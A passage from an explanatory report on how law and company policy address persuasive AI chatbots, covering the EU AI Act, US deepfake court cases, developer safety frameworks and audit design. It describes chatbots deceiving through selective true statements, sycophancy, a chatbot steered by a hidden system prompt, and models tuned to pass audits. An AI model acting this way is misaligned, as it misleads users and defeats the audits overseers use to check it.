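2. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

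In the earlier example, the construction company's chatbot told a resident three true things about a neighbouring town's bypass and left out the rest. The company could argue that it deceived nobody because every statement was accurate. A regulator could reply that the omissions made the answer as a whole misleading, and might also show that the resident would otherwise have voted against the road. But the regulator would still have to show significant harm. The resident cast a lawful vote, and any loss, such as a postponed school repair, is spread across the town and also depends on everyone else's votes.

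If a chatbot used the same kind of selective truths to talk a patient out of taking insulin, the harm would be obvious. The ban is much better suited to protecting individuals than collective decisions.

Article 50 would help the resident only slightly, because she would know that she was talking to an AI but not that the company had told it what to leave out. The Act's high-risk rules fit the case better, because they cover systems intended to influence how people vote in elections and referendums. They require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but they don't forbid one-sided arguments. The Omnibus has postponed these rules until the end of 2027.

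### American deepfake laws and free speech

American states have concentrated on deepfakes of candidates. By July 2026, 31 states had passed laws on them, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive political deepfakes even if they carry a disclaimer, but more states require a disclaimer instead. California, for example, requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

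Many of the laws apply only during a set period before an election, usually 90 days. In Texas the period is 30 days, so for the March primary it had not begun in January, when Ken Paxton shared the fake video of John Cornyn dancing.

Several of these laws have run into the First Amendment, which protects free speech and protects political speech most strongly.

| Law | What it targeted | Outcome |
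|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that failed to remove reported deepfakes of candidates | Struck down, August 2025 |
| California AB 2839 | People who shared deceptive AI election content | Struck down, August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Reckless sharing of deceptive media about candidates | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Minnesota's ban | Deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election | Still in force after an appeal, February 2026 |
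| Montana SB 25 | AI content that misrepresents a candidate | Blocked for two plaintiffs, September 2026 |

When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually ask whether the government has a compelling aim and has chosen the narrowest way to achieve it. In the California and Montana cases, they accepted that protecting elections is a compelling aim but found the laws too broad. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez ruled for a maker of parody videos and other plaintiffs against California's AB 2839, which let satirists post deepfakes only with a label. He found that the law both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

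A court struck down the other California law on a different ground, Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California has appealed, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for the winning side. There appears to be no ruling on the appeal yet.

Hawaii's law covered people who recklessly disregarded a *risk* of damaging a candidate's reputation or prospects, even if no actual harm occurred (Calvert, 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). A judge found this too broad, which is understandable because most attack adverts are meant to damage an opponent's prospects.

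The Montana case began when a political committee used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in flyers. Three of the candidates complained and the state's election commissioner opened an investigation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The judge blocked enforcement only against the committee and its treasurer, so the law still applies to everyone else.

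Minnesota's deepfake law has survived so far, but no court has found it constitutional. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld only a lower court's refusal to grant emergency relief.

The United States had no federal law on AI-generated political adverts as of June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). It also has no federal watermarking requirement, the think tank CEPA notes, while China requires both visible and hidden labels. Some older US federal rules do apply to AI. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its limits on automated calls cover AI-generated voices.

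Even if all the state laws survived in court, they would address only one source of false beliefs, fake depictions of candidates. They generally wouldn't cover a text bot that argues for a candidate in its own words, like the one in Wisconsin. Yet experiments provide far stronger evidence of persuasion for chatbots than for deepfakes.

### Developers' own rules

AI companies have two kinds of rules relevant to persuasion. Safety frameworks commit a company to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model passes a threshold. Usage policies list what customers may not do.

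| Company | Safety framework | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025 | Bans political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and discouraging people from voting |
| Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 | Google bans misleading claims about democratic processes made in order to deceive |
| Anthropic | Has thresholds for other dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for persuasion | Has allowed more political content since September 2025, but bans deception and the targeting of voters |

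OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate a model "high" if its persuasiveness was world-class by human standards, and committed not to release any model still rated "high" after safeguards were applied.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

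This reasoning fits much of the evidence. Most persuasive effects fade, and nobody has shown that a chatbot swung an election. But the decision also removed a commitment to test for persuasion before release, and the experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters began six months later. On a plain reading, that result would have come close to the old "high" threshold and might have passed it.

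Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm likely to result. The threshold is high, but it keeps manipulation among the risks to be tested. A hidden slant that moved an electorate by half a point might decide an election without making any single conversation look dangerous. Anthropic said in 2024 that it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

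Rules against using personal data to target voters address one of the weaker methods, since such data adds little to a chatbot's persuasive effect. Supplying plenty of facts works better but would be hard to ban, because chatbots are usually supposed to give people facts. A company's usage policies bind only its own customers, so a campaign could avoid them by training an open model.

### Better design and outside audits

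Changing the assistant affects everyone who uses it, including people who never read a label or a policy. The best-tested change is requiring it to make only accurate claims, which more than halved GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories. This requirement works less well against a persuader who selectively presents facts.

Developers can also reduce sycophancy, since a single instruction made one model much more accurate. But companies may be reluctant to do so because users rated an objective chatbot somewhat lower.

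Cited sources let readers check an answer, but sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU's test. The cited source may also be partisan, such as a candidate's own website. Presenting both sides is a reasonable rule for questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, but not for questions of fact.

Publishing complete system prompts would reveal the crudest kind of steering, such as the instruction behind Grok's remarks about South Africa, but not a slant that comes from training. Disclosure may matter most for chatbots run by political parties or companies, which have a clear reason to slant the answers. Users would learn more from a short statement of who runs the chatbot and for what purpose than from a long system prompt.

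Outside audits can catch changes that a company doesn't announce. Suppose an auditor regularly asks a chatbot which of two candidates better suits a certain kind of voter, and wants to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of answers favouring one of them. The auditor would need about 1,600 answers from before the change and 1,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which even a small research group could afford. Auditors would need to keep some questions secret, or developers could tune their models to the test.

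The harder problem is that a chatbot responds differently to an auditor's new account than to someone who has confided in it for a year. Researchers can recruit volunteers, as in the audit of ChatGPT's memory, or ask companies for access to real conversations. The second option would show much more but would expose private conversations to outsiders unless the companies removed identifying details first.

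### Could policing persuasion become information control?

A government that can punish manipulative speech may use that power against its critics. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, examine proposals for governments to use AI to detect and counter foreign influence campaigns. They call such measures "epistemic paternalism", or interfering with people without consulting them to make them better informed. A detection system would have to process data about many uninvolved people to distinguish them from propagandists, and would sometimes confuse the two. Lahmann and colleagues also consider the evidence of harm from such campaigns inconclusive. Governments could therefore justify these measures only as a precaution, with a legal basis and strict limits on their scope.

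The Montana case shows that the worry applies in democracies as well as authoritarian states. Candidates used a law against deception to start an official investigation of flyers that attacked them. The flyers may well have been misleading, but so is much ordinary campaigning, and an official who rules on one side's exaggerations will soon face demands to rule on the other side's.

Defenders of regulation can reply that without it, companies alone control what their chatbots say. xAI changed what Grok told people about Musk and Trump without asking its users, and a company can do this without a court hearing, a published rule or a right of appeal. This is a good argument for making companies accountable, but it doesn't show that governments should decide which answers are acceptable.

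A more convincing reply is that many useful rules don't require anyone to judge a political message. An official can establish whether a bot gave the wrong date for an election, whether an account's supposed owner exists, or who paid for a chatbot, without taking a view on immigration. Disclosure rules can still go too far, as the ruling on parody labels shows, but they don't restrict what a message argues. If the bypass chatbot had to display the construction company's name and its aim, the resident could treat it as she would the company's leaflet, and no official would have to decide what counts as a fair account of a bypass.
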